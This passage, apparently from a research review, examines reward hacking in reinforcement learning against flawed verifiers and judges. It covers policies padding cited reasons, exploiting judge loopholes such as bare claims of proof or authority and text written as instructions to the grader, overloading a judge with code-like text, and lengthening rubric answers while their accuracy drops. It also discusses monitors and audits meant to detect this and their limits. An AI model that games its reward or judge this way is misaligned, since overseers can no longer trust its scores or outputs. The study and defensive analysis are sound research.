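The audited models had little chance to learn to exploit the verifier. FactGRPO was the only one of the five methods that used VeriScore as its reward, and that reward barely rose during 400 steps. Only 50 of the 300 claims came from the FactGRPO model, and the verifier had accepted about 25 of them. The annotators would have agreed on perhaps 17 of those. Even if a tenth of the model's accepted claims had been false and had exploited the verifier, the audit would have found only one or two on average.

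KnowRL's refusals show how quickly a weakness in a reward can appear. Ignoring the smaller terms, a model that is right with probability *p* earns an average of 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1 by answering, and 1 by refusing. Refusing therefore earns more whenever *p* is below two thirds, as it is for most hard questions. Amatya and colleagues ran this reward with different settings, and the table gives the percentage of refusals in each fifth of training.

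| Training run | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised stage first, learning rate from the paper | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Supervised stage first, learning rate from the released code | 0.9% | 15.7% | 85.2% | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| No supervised stage, learning rate from the paper | 7.2% | 14.2% | 33.7% | 93.1% | 96.8% |

The learning rate in the released code is ten times the paper's, so each step changes the model more. The first two runs looked almost the same in the first fifth of training. At that point, the model in the second run almost never refused, although the reward already favoured refusing on most hard questions. The first run might have stayed safe for longer, or it might have been too short and gentle for the policy to discover refusals, which appeared in only about 1 in 500 answers.

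A refusal is easy to notice, unlike a false claim with a plausible source. The experiment also concerns a flaw in the formula, and a policy may have more trouble finding a flaw in a verifier. Still, the experiment shows that a model's good behavior after a little training doesn't guarantee that it will behave well after much more.

The FactGRPO run had a tenth of the published steps, so its failure to reach Meta's gains doesn't show that those gains were false. Amatya and colleagues make the same point about their original-setup run, which they treat as a test of a tenth of the budget. They trained each method only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs. For the common comparison, they used LoRA and a single 8-billion-parameter model. Their FLAME run on that model also learned from answers written by the older 70-billion-parameter model, though the method is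 meant to use the policy's own answers.

An audit could detect exploitation by sampling accepted claims at several points in a full-length FactGRPO run and having annotators look for their own evidence instead of reading only what the verifier read.

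## What policies learn from judges with known flaws

Auditing accepted claims requires people to decide which ones are true. Two experiments from 2026 instead used tasks where a program can determine the truth, so the researchers could compare the reward with the real quality of every answer during training. Neither task closely resembles factual writing. In one, the policy explains why a security system allowed or blocked a request, and in the other it solves maths problems. No verifier in either experiment searched for evidence, so the results cover only flawed verdicts.

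### One exact checker and seven flawed ones

Arunkumar and colleagues worked with access gates, programs that allow or block an action, such as an AI assistant's attempt to send an email. Each gate reads ten features of a request, including the tool, the type of data, the user's role and the number of earlier violations. It then applies the first matching rule in an ordered list. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can run the gate on all of them.

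The program can therefore compute which features settled a decision. Suppose a gate blocks a request and would still block it whatever values seven of the ten features took. The values of the other three are then a sufficient reason for the block, and a minimal one if no two of them would guarantee it.

The policy, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, wrote two to four sentences explaining each decision. A fixed program then picked out the features that the explanation cited. A citation here is the naming of a feature as a reason, without any reference to a document. The exact checker calculated two quantities:

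- precision, the share of cited features that belong to some minimal reason
- recall, the share of a minimal reason that the explanation covers, using whichever minimal reason it covers best

The true score is the F1 of the two, minus penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision.

Arunkumar and colleagues then made seven flawed verifiers by altering one stage of the exact checker at a time. Before training, they gave each verifier pairs of prepared explanations, some faithful, some incomplete and some padded with every feature, and measured how often it preferred the worse one. A tie counted as half an error. Each training run used a simplified form of GRPO for 150 steps, with eight explanations per group. One verifier supplied the reward while the exact checker scored the same explanations in the background.

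The table shows the policy's true score after this training, measured on 96 requests to gates that the policy had not trained on. Before the training, it scored 0.731. Where the table shows two numbers, they come from two runs.

| Verifier | Its flaw | Pairs ranked wrongly | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact checker | None | 0% | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Checks only whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 20.9% | 0.667, 0.639 |
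| Recall only | Ignores irrelevant citations | 19.3% | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | Checks the decision and ignores the reasons | 45.3% | 0.714 |
| Noise, 5% | Miscounts each feature at random, 5% of the time | 8.0% | 0.821 |
| Noise, 15% | The same, 15% of the time | 19.2% | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noise, 30% | The same, 30% of the time | 35.1% | 0.641 |
| Outdated rules | Lacks one of the gate's rules | 6.6% | 0.875, 0.840 |
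| Coarse categories | Cannot tell some related features apart | 3.6% | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Language-model judge | Uses Claude Haiku to pick out the cited features | 9.0% | 0.865 |

### Padding the reasons

The sufficiency verifier's standard for a good explanation was too low, and the policy learned to cite unnecessary features. In the first run, the verifier's score on the 96 requests reached 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The average number of cited features rose during training from 6.0 to 7.5 in the first run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the second.

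Late in training, the policy explained one blocked email by citing eight features, only three of which mattered. The explanation's precision was 3/8 and its recall was 1, so its true score was 0.55, but the sufficiency verifier gave it 1. An explanation that cites all ten features always scores 1 with this verifier, because no uncited features are left that could change the decision. The recall-only verifier has the same weakness, and training against it had the same effect. At the end of training, it gave a score of 0.974, while the true score was 0.692.

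The average length of the padded explanations fell from 65 to 57 words in the first run, so someone monitoring only answer length would not have noticed the padding.

The policies trained with the exact checker reached 0.871 on average, compared with 0.653 for those trained with the sufficiency verifier. About a third of that gap came from the verifier-trained policies falling below their starting score, and the rest came from improvement they failed to make.

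Citation padding resembles the filler claims in the answer about Leon Wildes, because both rewards credit what is present and don't penalise what is superfluous. In factual writing, the closest equivalent would be a verifier that judges whether a claim's cited sources, taken together, support it. An extra source would rarely lower that verdict, so a policy could gain by attaching several sources to each claim in case one of them fits. Nobody has tested this directly. Arunkumar and colleagues recommend adding a precision term to such rewards to penalise citations that contribute nothing.

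Padding can go unnoticed even when the score is exact. Arunkumar and colleagues also tested the policies on five gates adapted from real, publicly available access rules. The padding policy cited nearly every relevant feature (recall 0.965), but its precision was 0.702, slightly below the untrained model's 0.717. Its overall F1 of 0.779 was the highest of the six models tested, though the differences in F1 were within the margin of error. The F1 formula rewarded indiscriminate citation on these gates, which was visible only in the separate precision and recall figures.

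### Flaws that did little harm

Outdated rules, coarse categories and the language-model judge did little or no harm. The outdated verifier often misjudged how good an explanation was. At the end of the second run, its own reward was 0.458, while the policy's true score was 0.840. But it usually ranked the better of two explanations higher, and GRPO uses only the comparison within a group. Arunkumar and colleagues had set a loss of 0.05 as the limit for a harmless flaw, and only the second run with coarse categories exceeded it, at 0.065.

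At the start of training, the language-model judge scored explanations at 0.884 on average when the true figure was 0.731. The researchers informally expected the policy to exploit this overscoring, but it did not. The judge had ranked explanations fairly well in the test on prepared pairs, and this ranking turned out to matter more than the average score. This was a single run, and the judge only listed the features that an explanation mentioned, while the exact rules did the rest. The result is therefore weak evidence about judges that decide whether a passage supports a claim.

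Higher rates of random error harmed the policy. With 15% noise, about 80% of explanations contained at least one miscounted feature, and the policy ended below its starting score. The same noise level did far more damage under an earlier training recipe that did not limit the size of each update, where the true score fell to 0.083. One run with the exact checker also collapsed under that recipe, to 0.401, so a collapse alone does not prove reward hacking.

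With the outcome-only verifier, by contrast, the policy stopped learning. Nearly every explanation stated the right decision, so all eight in a group usually got the same reward, and 137 of the 150 steps produced no update. The policy's true score drifted slightly downward.

In these runs, Arunkumar and colleagues found that the loss relative to the exact checker was roughly proportional to the verifier's ranking errors multiplied by the share of steps that produced an update. For the same ranking error, verifiers that overrated explanations did 2.3 times as much damage as those that underrated them. The policy can learn the behaviour that a generous verifier wrongly rewards, while a strict verifier mainly wastes some of the reward signal.

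The researchers repeated the experiment with different software on the same model and on Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model. The sufficiency verifier caused a loss in all ten comparisons, clearly exceeding the margin of error in seven. The losses were 0.017–0.096, smaller than the 0.218 in the original runs. Changes to the number of trained weights, the numerical precision and the length of training did not explain the difference. Phi lost only 0.017 at first, but it lost 0.087 after a longer supervised stage had improved its performance on the task. This suggests that a policy needs some competence before it can exploit the verifier, so experiments with very weak models should be interpreted with caution.

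### A flaw must be sampled and rewarded

The policy found padding easily because it already padded its explanations. At the start of training it cited five or six features per explanation, while the policies trained with the exact checker ended at about four. GRPO can only reinforce answers that the policy writes, so a flaw in the judge has no effect until the policy writes an answer that exploits it.

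Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turned this condition into a number that researchers can measure before training:

exposure = answers per training step × share of answers with the flawed pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

The exposure is the expected number of rewarded bad answers per step at the start of training. It is zero if the policy never produces the pattern or the judge never accepts it.

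The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, solved maths problems with whole-number answers. Seven language models acted as judges, comparing its final answer with a reference answer. They had no retrieved evidence, so their mistakes differ from those of a claim checker. A rule-based program, hidden from the policy, determined which answers were actually correct.

Earlier studies had found that some judges accept answers with no mathematical content. Lyu and colleagues sorted these answers into 14 patterns, including empty symbols, random characters, bare assertions that the answer is correct, and text written as an instruction to the grader. Only 19 of the policy's 174,760 starting answers fell into any of these patterns. With 256 answers per step, the exposure would be 256 × 19 / 174,760, or about 0.03, even if the judge accepted all of them. In the main experiment, the policy exploited no pattern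 with an exposure below 1.92, about 70 times as high.

Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns before reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, replacing some with examples of the patterns so that each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the set. They then measured how often the policy produced each pattern and how often each judge accepted it. Reinforcement learning ran for 300 steps. They counted a pattern as exploited when the share of wrong but accepted answers of that type rose by at least 5 percentage points in two successive tests.

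The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The researchers ran ten more to test predictions recorded in advance. In four of these, they used a rule to reject one of the patterns, as a developer might after discovering it. In the other six, they planted only two patterns, in 3–3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. The table shows how often each measure identified the pattern that the policy exploited first.

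| Runs | Runs with exploitation | Exposure | Judge's acceptance rate alone | Policy's frequency alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main runs | 12 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| One pattern blocked by a rule | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Two patterns planted | 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

In one of the two-pattern runs, the policy claimed authority for its answer in 2.13% of answers, and the judge accepted 61% of those claims. The policy made a bare claim of proof in 0.59% of answers, and the judge accepted 90% of those. The exposure was 3.33 for claims of authority and 1.35 for claims of proof. Testing the judge alone would have suggested that the policy would exploit the claim of proof first, but it exploited the claim of authority first, at step 60. Lyu and colleagues had predicted step 82, with a range from 44 to 153.

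They chose these pairs so that exposure and one of the simpler measures would disagree, and they trained only when one pattern's exposure was at least 1.3 times the other's. The simpler measures might do better, and exposure somewhat worse, on patterns that arise naturally.

A judge's accuracy on normal answers poorly predicted whether the policy would exploit it. One judge graded 97.9% of the policy's normal answers correctly, and the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model that judge was made from scored 93.3%, and the policy exploited it in one of three. Accuracy on normal answers is weak evidence of how a judge will grade answers that hardly ever occur before training. The policy never exploited xVerify, a small model built for checking answers, which accepted no pattern on more than 0.4% of problems. The researchers also tested Qwen3.8-27B but did not train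 against it, because it accepted no pattern on more than 1.5% of problems.

### When an accepted flaw pays more than an ordinary answer

Answers with an accepted flaw also have to score higher than the others in their group for the policy to learn the flaw. The one wrong prediction in the table, based on exposure, was that the policy would learn to imitate a system message. The judge accepted only 30% of such answers, compared with 26% of the policy's answers overall. Imitating a system message was therefore hardly better than trying to solve the problem, and the policy did not take it up.

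The same effect explains why exploitation occurred only on hard problems. At the start of training, the judges that could be fooled accepted 19–23% of answers to hard problems and 61–67% of answers to easy ones. In a group of eight, the advantage of an accepted answer is

√(7(1 − q) / 8q),

where q is the share of the group that the judge accepts. This gives about 1.9 when q is 0.2 and about 0.7 when q is 0.65. A worthless answer that passes on a hard problem is often the only success in its group, so GRPO reinforces it strongly. On an easy problem it is one success among many.

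Exposure predicts only the first exploit, because the policy's behavior changes during training. In three of the six two-pattern runs, the other planted pattern overtook the first exploit 10, 20 and 130 steps later. It had started with low exposure, but the judge accepted it more often. Once the first exploit filled most of each group, only a pattern with a higher acceptance rate could still become more common.

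The evidence comes from one small policy and a fixed list of known patterns, and a larger model could find others. A run of 300 steps is also short. Lyu and colleagues fitted a curve to the timing of the exploits in their main runs. If that curve is extended far beyond their data, the first exploit at the unplanted rate would come after about 11,000 steps, or nearly 3 million answers. This is only a rough guess, but it suggests that a rare flaw could still matter in a very long run.

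### Learned phrasing in factual answers

In factual writing, nobody needs to plant the flaws. A policy asked about an obscure person already guesses dates and adds background. For every method that wrote long biographies, Amatya and colleagues found apparent filler in more than a third of them. The first half of the condition is therefore usually met before training begins, which leaves the question of whether the verifier rewards these habits more than honest answers.

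The same condition applies to learned phrasing, such as wording a false claim so that the verifier retrieves web pages with the same mistake. A policy words the same claim differently across answers, so it tries many phrasings without intending to deceive. Training favours a phrasing only if the verifier rewards it more than the others.

A false claim also has to pass more often than the policy's usual claims to raise the score. Suppose one kind of false claim passes 60% of the time. In Amatya and colleagues' comparison, the verifier accepted about 43% of the untrained model's claims in biographies, so this kind of claim would raise the score on an average biography but lower it on a subject where 80% of the policy's claims pass. As with the maths problems, the pressure to exploit the verifier should be strongest where the policy is least accurate.

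Training length also matters. In the main maths runs, the winning pattern had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times before it became dominant. Meta's factuality run generated 16,000 answers in its reinforcement-learning stage, so a phrase in 1% of them would appear about 160 times. If a similar threshold applied, which is untested, that run was too short for such a rare phrase to spread, but more than long enough for a habit found in a third of the answers.

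### Why the reward record cannot reveal accepted errors

Arunkumar and colleagues could detect the padding because they had an exact checker. Most factual training has only the verifier's verdicts. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove that these verdicts are not enough to identify which accepted answers are wrong. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check supplies the reward.

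Their model sorts answers into correct answers, accepted errors (wrong answers that pass), and rejected answers. Two quantities describe the state of training. The acceptance rate *p* is the share of all answers that pass, and *q* is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The average reward is *p* regardless of *q*, and the share of correct answers is *p*(1 − *q*).

Suppose the policy starts with *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.2, so 40% of its answers are correct. If training raises *p* to 0.7 and *q* to 0.5, the reward rises by 0.2, but only 35% of its answers are correct. The share of correct answers falls whenever the loss from more frequent errors among accepted answers outweighs the gain from higher acceptance.

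The main result on growth gives the exact condition under which *q* rises at a given moment. For each group of answers there is an average direction in which the model's weights would have to move to make that group more likely. With G for correct answers, H for accepted errors and N for rejected answers, *q* rises if and only if

(H − G) · (G − N) + *q* × |H − G|² > 0.

The second term can never be negative, and it grows with *q*. Accepted errors contribute to the update in proportion to how common they are, so they tend to reinforce themselves. The first term can have either sign. It is positive if moving the model from rejected answers towards correct ones also moves it from correct answers towards accepted errors. This might happen when a model learns to write specific, confident biographies, if training raises the probability of invented details even faster than that of true ones. If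 the first term is negative and large enough, the share of errors shrinks without intervention.

The starting mix of answers therefore matters, as it does for exposure. In a small simulation by Moya and colleagues, correctness rose steadily when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start. When 30% were wrong, it rose and then fell, and when 50% were wrong, it fell throughout.

Their argument about detection compares two cases with the same verifier and the same policy. In one, every accepted answer is correct, and in the other, some are wrong. The verifier gives the same verdicts in both, so the rewards, updates and answers are also identical. A monitor that sees only this record therefore cannot tell the cases apart, and no adjustment based on the record alone can be guaranteed to reduce errors without also reducing correct answers.

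The proof does not cover monitors that have more information about the task. In the access-gate experiment, the answers visibly cited more and more features, and anyone who knew that three or four reasons are usually enough would have been suspicious. A separate verifier also adds information to the extent that its mistakes differ from the training verifier's.

### Repairing a verifier during training

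Moya and colleagues propose getting the missing information from audits that establish whether accepted answers are correct. Their correction adds a second push to each training step, away from the errors found in the audits, after removing any part of that push that would change the overall acceptance rate. Because every accepted answer is either correct or an error, any reduction this push makes in accepted errors is matched by an equal increase in correct answers. The method reduces errors only if the push is stronger than the verifier's pressure towards them. The formal guarantee also requires the audits to cover every error the policy produces, although a sample can be enough in practice.

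In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2-0.5B to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was wrong in all the others. After ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct. With a correction based on audits of accepted answers, 97.2% were correct when the researchers audited every accepted answer, and 95.2% when they audited a quarter. The task suited auditing because the hint supplied one obvious type of error. False claims in biographies are much more varied, so auditing some of them may not teach the policy to avoid the rest.

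Auditing factual answers is also slow and expensive. At Chen and colleagues' estimate of $4 per answer, auditing a quarter of the 16,000 answers in Meta's run would have cost about $16,000. Auditors would also make mistakes, since even the annotators in Amatya and colleagues' study sometimes disagreed.

Moya and colleagues' guarantee that correct answers increase assumes that the verifier accepts every correct answer, which factual verifiers do not do. In the hand-checked sample from Amatya and colleagues' study, about a third of the rejected claims were supported. With such a verifier, the correction could reduce accepted errors, but the policy could also stop writing true claims that the verifier rejects, and total correctness could fall. Audits used to repair a factual reward should therefore check rejected claims too. The result that the reward record cannot reveal accepted errors still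 holds when there are false rejections.

The theory also assumes that the verifier stays the same throughout training, so it does not cover what happens when developers change it halfway. Lyu and colleagues' runs with a blocked pattern come closest to testing this. In all four, the policy still exploited the judge. When the rule blocked the pattern that had won before, the policy moved to another one, and exploitation began only 10 or 20 steps later. When the rule blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, the previous winner won again, because the policy had not been relying on the blocked pattern.

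A broader check can work better. In *Gaia2*, a benchmark of tasks in simulated phone apps, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) report training an agent with their verifier as its reward. The agent learned to send meaningless, increasingly complex code-like text, which overloaded the language-model judge and was marked correct. Adding a general check on the style of the agent's messages stopped this in later experiments.

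## Whether a stronger verifier prevents reward hacking

Two studies tested how much a better verifier helps, and they emphasise opposite results. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found that a policy learned to exploit a weak verifier, and that a strong verifier reduced this exploitation but didn't eliminate it. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) found that some inexpensive verifiers trained policies nearly as well as the best verifiers tested.

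In both studies, the verifier reads a question, an answer and a rubric, and decides whether the answer meets each criterion. It is not a claim checker and does not search for evidence. For example, one medical criterion requires the answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy. The rubric already contains this fact, so the verifier only has to find it in the answer.

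### A weak and a strong verifier on the same rubrics

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the verifier marked as met. In each domain, they trained one policy with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and another with GPT-OSS-120B, keeping the other settings the same.

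The reference verifier was a panel of three models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which judged the same answers against the same rubrics but never supplied a reward. On answers from the untrained policy, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both domains. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and most of its errors were false acceptances.

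The main measure is the exploitation rate, which covers only the credit that the policy has just gained. Every 25 training steps, the policy answered the same 300 test prompts. A criterion counts as newly credited if the training verifier marks it as met now but did not do so 25 steps earlier. Then

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited criteria.

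If the verifier newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%. Mahmoud and colleagues treat this rate as a lower bound on wrongly given credit, because a criterion isn't counted as wrongly credited if even one panel member accepts it.

With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. When the medical run was repeated with GPT-4o-mini and policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, both policies' rates started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, so larger policies exploited the verifier just as much.

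The starting level of 39% is close to what GPT-4o-mini's ordinary errors would produce, so it does not show that the policy had already learned to cheat. The untrained policy met only about a quarter of the medical criteria by the panel's standard. If 25 of every 100 criteria are met, and GPT-4o-mini misses 6.8 of those and wrongly credits 10.3 others (its error rates in medicine), it credits 28.5 criteria, and 36% of that credit is wrong. The rise from the starting level is better evidence of hacking, though it may be partly an artefact. A criterion that the policy meets, drops and meets again counts as new each time, and these repeats make up more of the new credit once real progress slows. But the rate did not climb under the strong verifier, even after that policy's progress had levelled off, so repeats are unlikely to explain the whole rise.

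HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, was a more independent test. GPT-4.1 graded each medical policy on 1,000 HealthBench examples. The scores below are on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Training step | Weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) | Strong verifier (GPT-OSS-120B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 50 | 24.5 | 24.5 |
| 100 | 25.5 | 26.6 |
| 200 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
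| 350 | 28.5 | 31.9 |
| 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

The policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and then declined. Mahmoud and colleagues report that it had lost a quarter of its earlier gain by step 450, but the scores they list give about 19%. The policy trained with the strong verifier improved until step 350 and then levelled off. Training with the weak verifier still helped overall, with a net gain of about 6 points compared with 10 for the strong verifier.

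The panel is a stronger reference than GPT-4o-mini, but not clearly stronger than GPT-OSS-120B. A separate comparison with labels from medical and science experts used a measure that weights met and unmet criteria equally. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, GPT-OSS-120B about 80, and GPT-4o-mini about 75. The gap of roughly five points in expert agreement between GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4o-mini coincided with a large difference in exploitation.

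As verifiers, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B made the same kinds of mistakes. GPT-5.4 described why each of 53,447 wrongly credited criteria had passed, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. In 36% of cases, the verifier accepted an answer that met only part of a compound criterion. In 35%, it treated something unstated as stated, and in the remaining 29% it accepted a related concept or a general topic match. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions.

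### More criteria met, worse answers

Training with the strong verifier did not make the answers better overall. Mahmoud and colleagues showed the panel of three models pairs of medical answers, one from the untrained model and one from the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it judged by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric.

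| Quality, judged without the rubric | Untrained model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics gave little weight to the qualities that declined. By the researchers' count, 90.2% of the rubric weight went to criteria that rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature. Only 3.6% went to criteria that required the verifier to check that statements were correct, and another 5.0% to criteria about avoiding something. Over training, the share of "contain this" criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

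Longer answers contained more false claims. For a given prompt, answers that met more of the "contain this" criteria also tended to make more claims and more false ones, but the proportion that were false apparently hardly changed. Factual precision could therefore stay level while readers received more false claims.

In the comparison without the rubric, the instructions made concision one of the five rated qualities and told the judges to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it probably widened the gap. The judges also had no documents to consult, so they rated factual accuracy from memory. On HealthBench prompts, where the answers lengthened less, the overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41.

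In the medical runs, the overall rating from one of the three judges fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and by 0.95 points with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. The stronger verifier more than halved the decline, but it could not penalise faults that the incomplete rubric did not mention.

### A warning sign that needs no verifier

Calculating the exploitation rate requires three expensive models at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which needs only the policy and the rubric. At each checkpoint:

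1. The researchers put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to each test prompt.
2. They calculate the log-probability that the policy assigns to these answers, averaged per token, with the rubric still in view.
3. They calculate it again for the same answers with the rubric removed.
4. The gap is the value without the rubric minus the value with it.

Suppose the value is −0.5 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, so the gap is −0.4. If later training brings the value without the rubric to −0.7, the gap shrinks to −0.2. The policy has become more likely to write, without seeing the rubric, the answers it would write if it saw it. This is a useful target because the models could already satisfy most criteria when shown them. The untrained medical policy scored 0.75 with the panel when it saw the rubric and 0.25 when it did not.

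The gap followed the panel's reward closely in all four main runs, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak. Under the weak verifiers, the gap stopped improving in mid-training, while the training reward kept rising almost to the end. A developer could therefore have used the gap to stop training near the panel's peak.

However, the signal can show only that the policy has stopped learning what the rubric asks for. Under the strong verifier, the gap kept narrowing until the last checkpoint, yet judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model to that final policy. The gap would not have shown the loss in correctness or concision.

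### Twelve verifiers, most of them cheap

Plesner and colleagues, at Handshake AI and ETH Zurich, screened 52 models as rubric graders and selected 12 as training verifiers. They used GRPO to train Qwen3 policies of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on HealthBench. They also trained the largest size on the finance and legal parts of PRBench, a set of professional questions with expert rubrics. Three reference models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, graded the trained policies but supplied no rewards.

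Their main measure of agreement is an F1 score, the harmonic mean of two shares. The first is the share of criteria credited by the training verifier that the reference model also credits. The second is the share of criteria credited by the reference model that the training verifier also credits. This score is unrelated to VeriScore's F1@K, although the two formulas have the same form. The table gives this score and the trained policies' results on the hard part of HealthBench, on a scale of 0 to 100.

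| Training verifier | Agreement (F1) | 8-billion policy | 1.7-billion policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 16 | 8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 34 | 26 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.79 | 31 | 20 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.78 | 28 | 21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 34 | 27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 8 | 6 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 32 | – |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 29 | 19 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 21 | 3 |

A verifier's agreement score only loosely predicted how well the policy trained with it performed. Qwen3 Next 80B trailed GPT-OSS-20B by 13 points of F1 but trained a slightly better 8-billion-parameter policy. Gemma 4 26B did as well as the larger Gemma and better than the much more expensive Grok 4.20. On average over the three domains, the policy trained with Gemma 4 26B scored one point below the best policy on each test, and grading with it cost 98.8% less than grading with a reference model. The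 researchers picked Gemma 4 26B after seeing the results, so a developer choosing a verifier beforehand might do worse. Policies trained with verifiers chosen by their cheaper rule, which takes the least expensive verifier with at least 80% accuracy, finished 2.7 points behind on average and 6.2 points behind on the full HealthBench test.

"Good enough" also means close to the best verifier that Plesner and colleagues tried. They could not afford to train with a reference model, so nobody knows how much better a policy trained with one would have been.

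Some verifiers failed badly. With LFM2 24B as the verifier, the smallest policy's average answer length fell from 808 tokens to about one within 50 steps. With Qwen3 8B, every policy ended below its starting score even though agreement was a respectable 0.76, and the researchers did not find the cause. The paper's title suggests more robustness to errors than these cases support, though its conclusions are more careful.

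### Why the emphases differ

| | Study of reward hacking | Study of cheap verifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Medicine and science | Medicine, finance and law |
| Policies | Qwen2.5, 7 to 32 billion parameters | Qwen3, 1.7 to 8 billion |
| Medical training | About 475 steps, 1 million answers | About 100 steps, 96,000 answers |
| Training verifiers | GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B | Twelve, from LFM2 24B to Grok 4.20 |
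| Final judges | Frontier models, with and without the rubric | Frontier models with the rubric only |

The length of training could explain much of the difference. The first study's medical run generated about 2,000 answers per step, so it reached 96,000 answers shortly before step 50, when its two policies had identical HealthBench scores. At step 100 they were about one point apart. By either count, a comparison as short as Plesner and colleagues' would have ended long before the weak verifier's policy began to decline, and the weak verifier would have seemed good enough. The conversion is rough because Plesner and colleagues used no effective penalty for drifting from the starting model, and their policies improved faster.

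The strength of the verifiers is a less convincing explanation. GPT-4o-mini's 83% agreement in medicine would put it near the top of Plesner and colleagues' list, but the percentages come from different answers and references. GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B, which appear in both studies, score 9 or 10 points lower in the second. If GPT-4o-mini's score fell by as much, it would be near that of Ministral 14B, whose 8-billion-parameter policy finished 5 points behind the best on the hard questions. GPT-4o-mini's policy was about 4 points behind at the end of the first study. This conversion is uncertain because a third shared model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, scored higher in the second study. But the weaker verifiers seem to have lowered performance by about as much in both studies, and the studies differ more in how much importance they give such a loss.

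The choice of judge probably matters most for the finding about rubrics. Plesner and colleagues scored their policies only against rubrics, so they could not have detected answers that met more criteria while becoming less accurate or relevant. They ran no dedicated test for reward hacking. PRBench answers grew from roughly 2,000 to 4,900 tokens, just under the limit of 5,000, whichever verifier they used, but they could not tell whether the extra text was useful. HealthBench and PRBench rubrics subtract points for undesirable content, whereas the rubrics in the first study had only positive weights, so Plesner and colleagues' policies may have had less to gain from padding.

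GPT-OSS-120B, the first study's strong verifier, did not prevent long answers in other studies either. In Plesner and colleagues' finance run, it was the second most accurate of eight verifiers, but the policy trained with it ran into the token limit in 96% of answers and scored 38, compared with 45 or 46 for six of the others. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) used it to train a 4-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics and cut the test answers off at 4,000 characters. The policy hit that limit 97% of the time and scored 20.8, below the untrained model's 26.6. Changing the reward helped more there than a stronger verifier would have. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, a length penalty halved the average answer length and raised the score from 29.6 to 31.4.

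Other studies support the narrower claim that accuracy does not determine a verifier's value in training. In *QUBRIC* (2026), a judge with 32 billion parameters trained policies about as well as one with 235 billion. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that scores from 0 to 10 gave better policies than yes-or-no verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons, although the scores were not consistently more accurate. The scores also produced fewer ties within GRPO's groups. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, however, the same scale let a policy exploit the verifier's stylistic preferences, so the advantage of 0-to-10 scores may not last in longer training.

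### Errors that a policy can learn

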